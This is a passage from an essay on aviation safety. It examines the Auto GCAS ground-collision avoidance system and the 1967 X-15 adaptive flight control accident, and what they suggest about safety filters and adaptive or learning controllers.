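*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that the system (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The totals may differ only because they were last updated at different times, since AFRL had earlier counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent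 nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

This record supports the idea behind safety filters, since a monitor and a simple backup manoeuvre have prevented fatal crashes without needing information about the pilot's intentions.

The case for using the same design with a learning controller is weaker. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the backup manoeuvre doesn't change. A pilot rarely flies so low that the system has to intervene, but a learner that explores the edge of its recoverable set could trigger it on every flight. Any error in the model would then have many more chances to cause an accident. The number of saves also doesn't show how reliable the system is, because it leaves out the dangerous dives from which the system failed to recover the aircraft. A full assessment would also count unnecessary activations.

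### The adaptive controller on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. At high altitude the air was too thin for its control surfaces to have much effect, but they became effective again as the aircraft descended. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the stability system's gain, which determines how strongly the control surfaces respond to an unwanted rotation. The third had an adaptive system that adjusted the gain automatically.

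NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that continuously probed how much gain the aircraft could tolerate. It raised the gain until the controls were on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Because the oscillation revealed the limit, the designers didn't need an accurate aerodynamic model. NASA judged the adaptive aircraft better than the other two X-15s for flights outside the atmosphere.

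The method had a dangerous weakness because the control surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. A large or rapid command could overload the electronics and hide the small oscillation that the system used to set the gain. The gain then increased when it should have decreased, and the controls became unstable. Once the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, the oscillation sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch correction could leave no movement for roll control. This briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

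The aircraft was lost on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, sparks from the motor of an experiment on the wing disrupted the aircraft's electrical system one minute after launch. Adams reported malfunction lights and then the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

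Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the accident to the electrical fault, which came from equipment never tested for flight conditions. They also judge that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first signs of trouble. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* similarly describes the electrical problem as the initial cause and the adaptive system as a contributor.

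The accident therefore shows how an adaptive controller can make an emergency worse when a physical limit corrupts the information it uses to adapt, not that a learning experiment went too far. An uncertainty set that covered every possible aerodynamic coefficient but left out how fast the control surfaces can move would not have included this failure.

Adams could have switched the adaptive system off, and Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the oscillations. But this fallback depended on a pilot with an extremely heavy workload and unreliable instruments. Auto GCAS avoids this weakness by acting without the pilot.

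Before the accident, the adaptive system had completed 64 flights without the loss of the aircraft. If those flights were independent and equally risky, that record is still compatible with a loss rate of up to about 5% per flight. The brief losses of roll control were more specific evidence about the risk than the number of safe landings, because they revealed the mechanism that later contributed to the crash.

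*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace up to that time to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. How reassuring this is depends on how many such vehicles crews have flown, because a count of accidents alone doesn't give a failure rate. Engineers have continued to use ideas from the X-15's controller, including in an adaptive control system for NASA's Space Launch System rocket.
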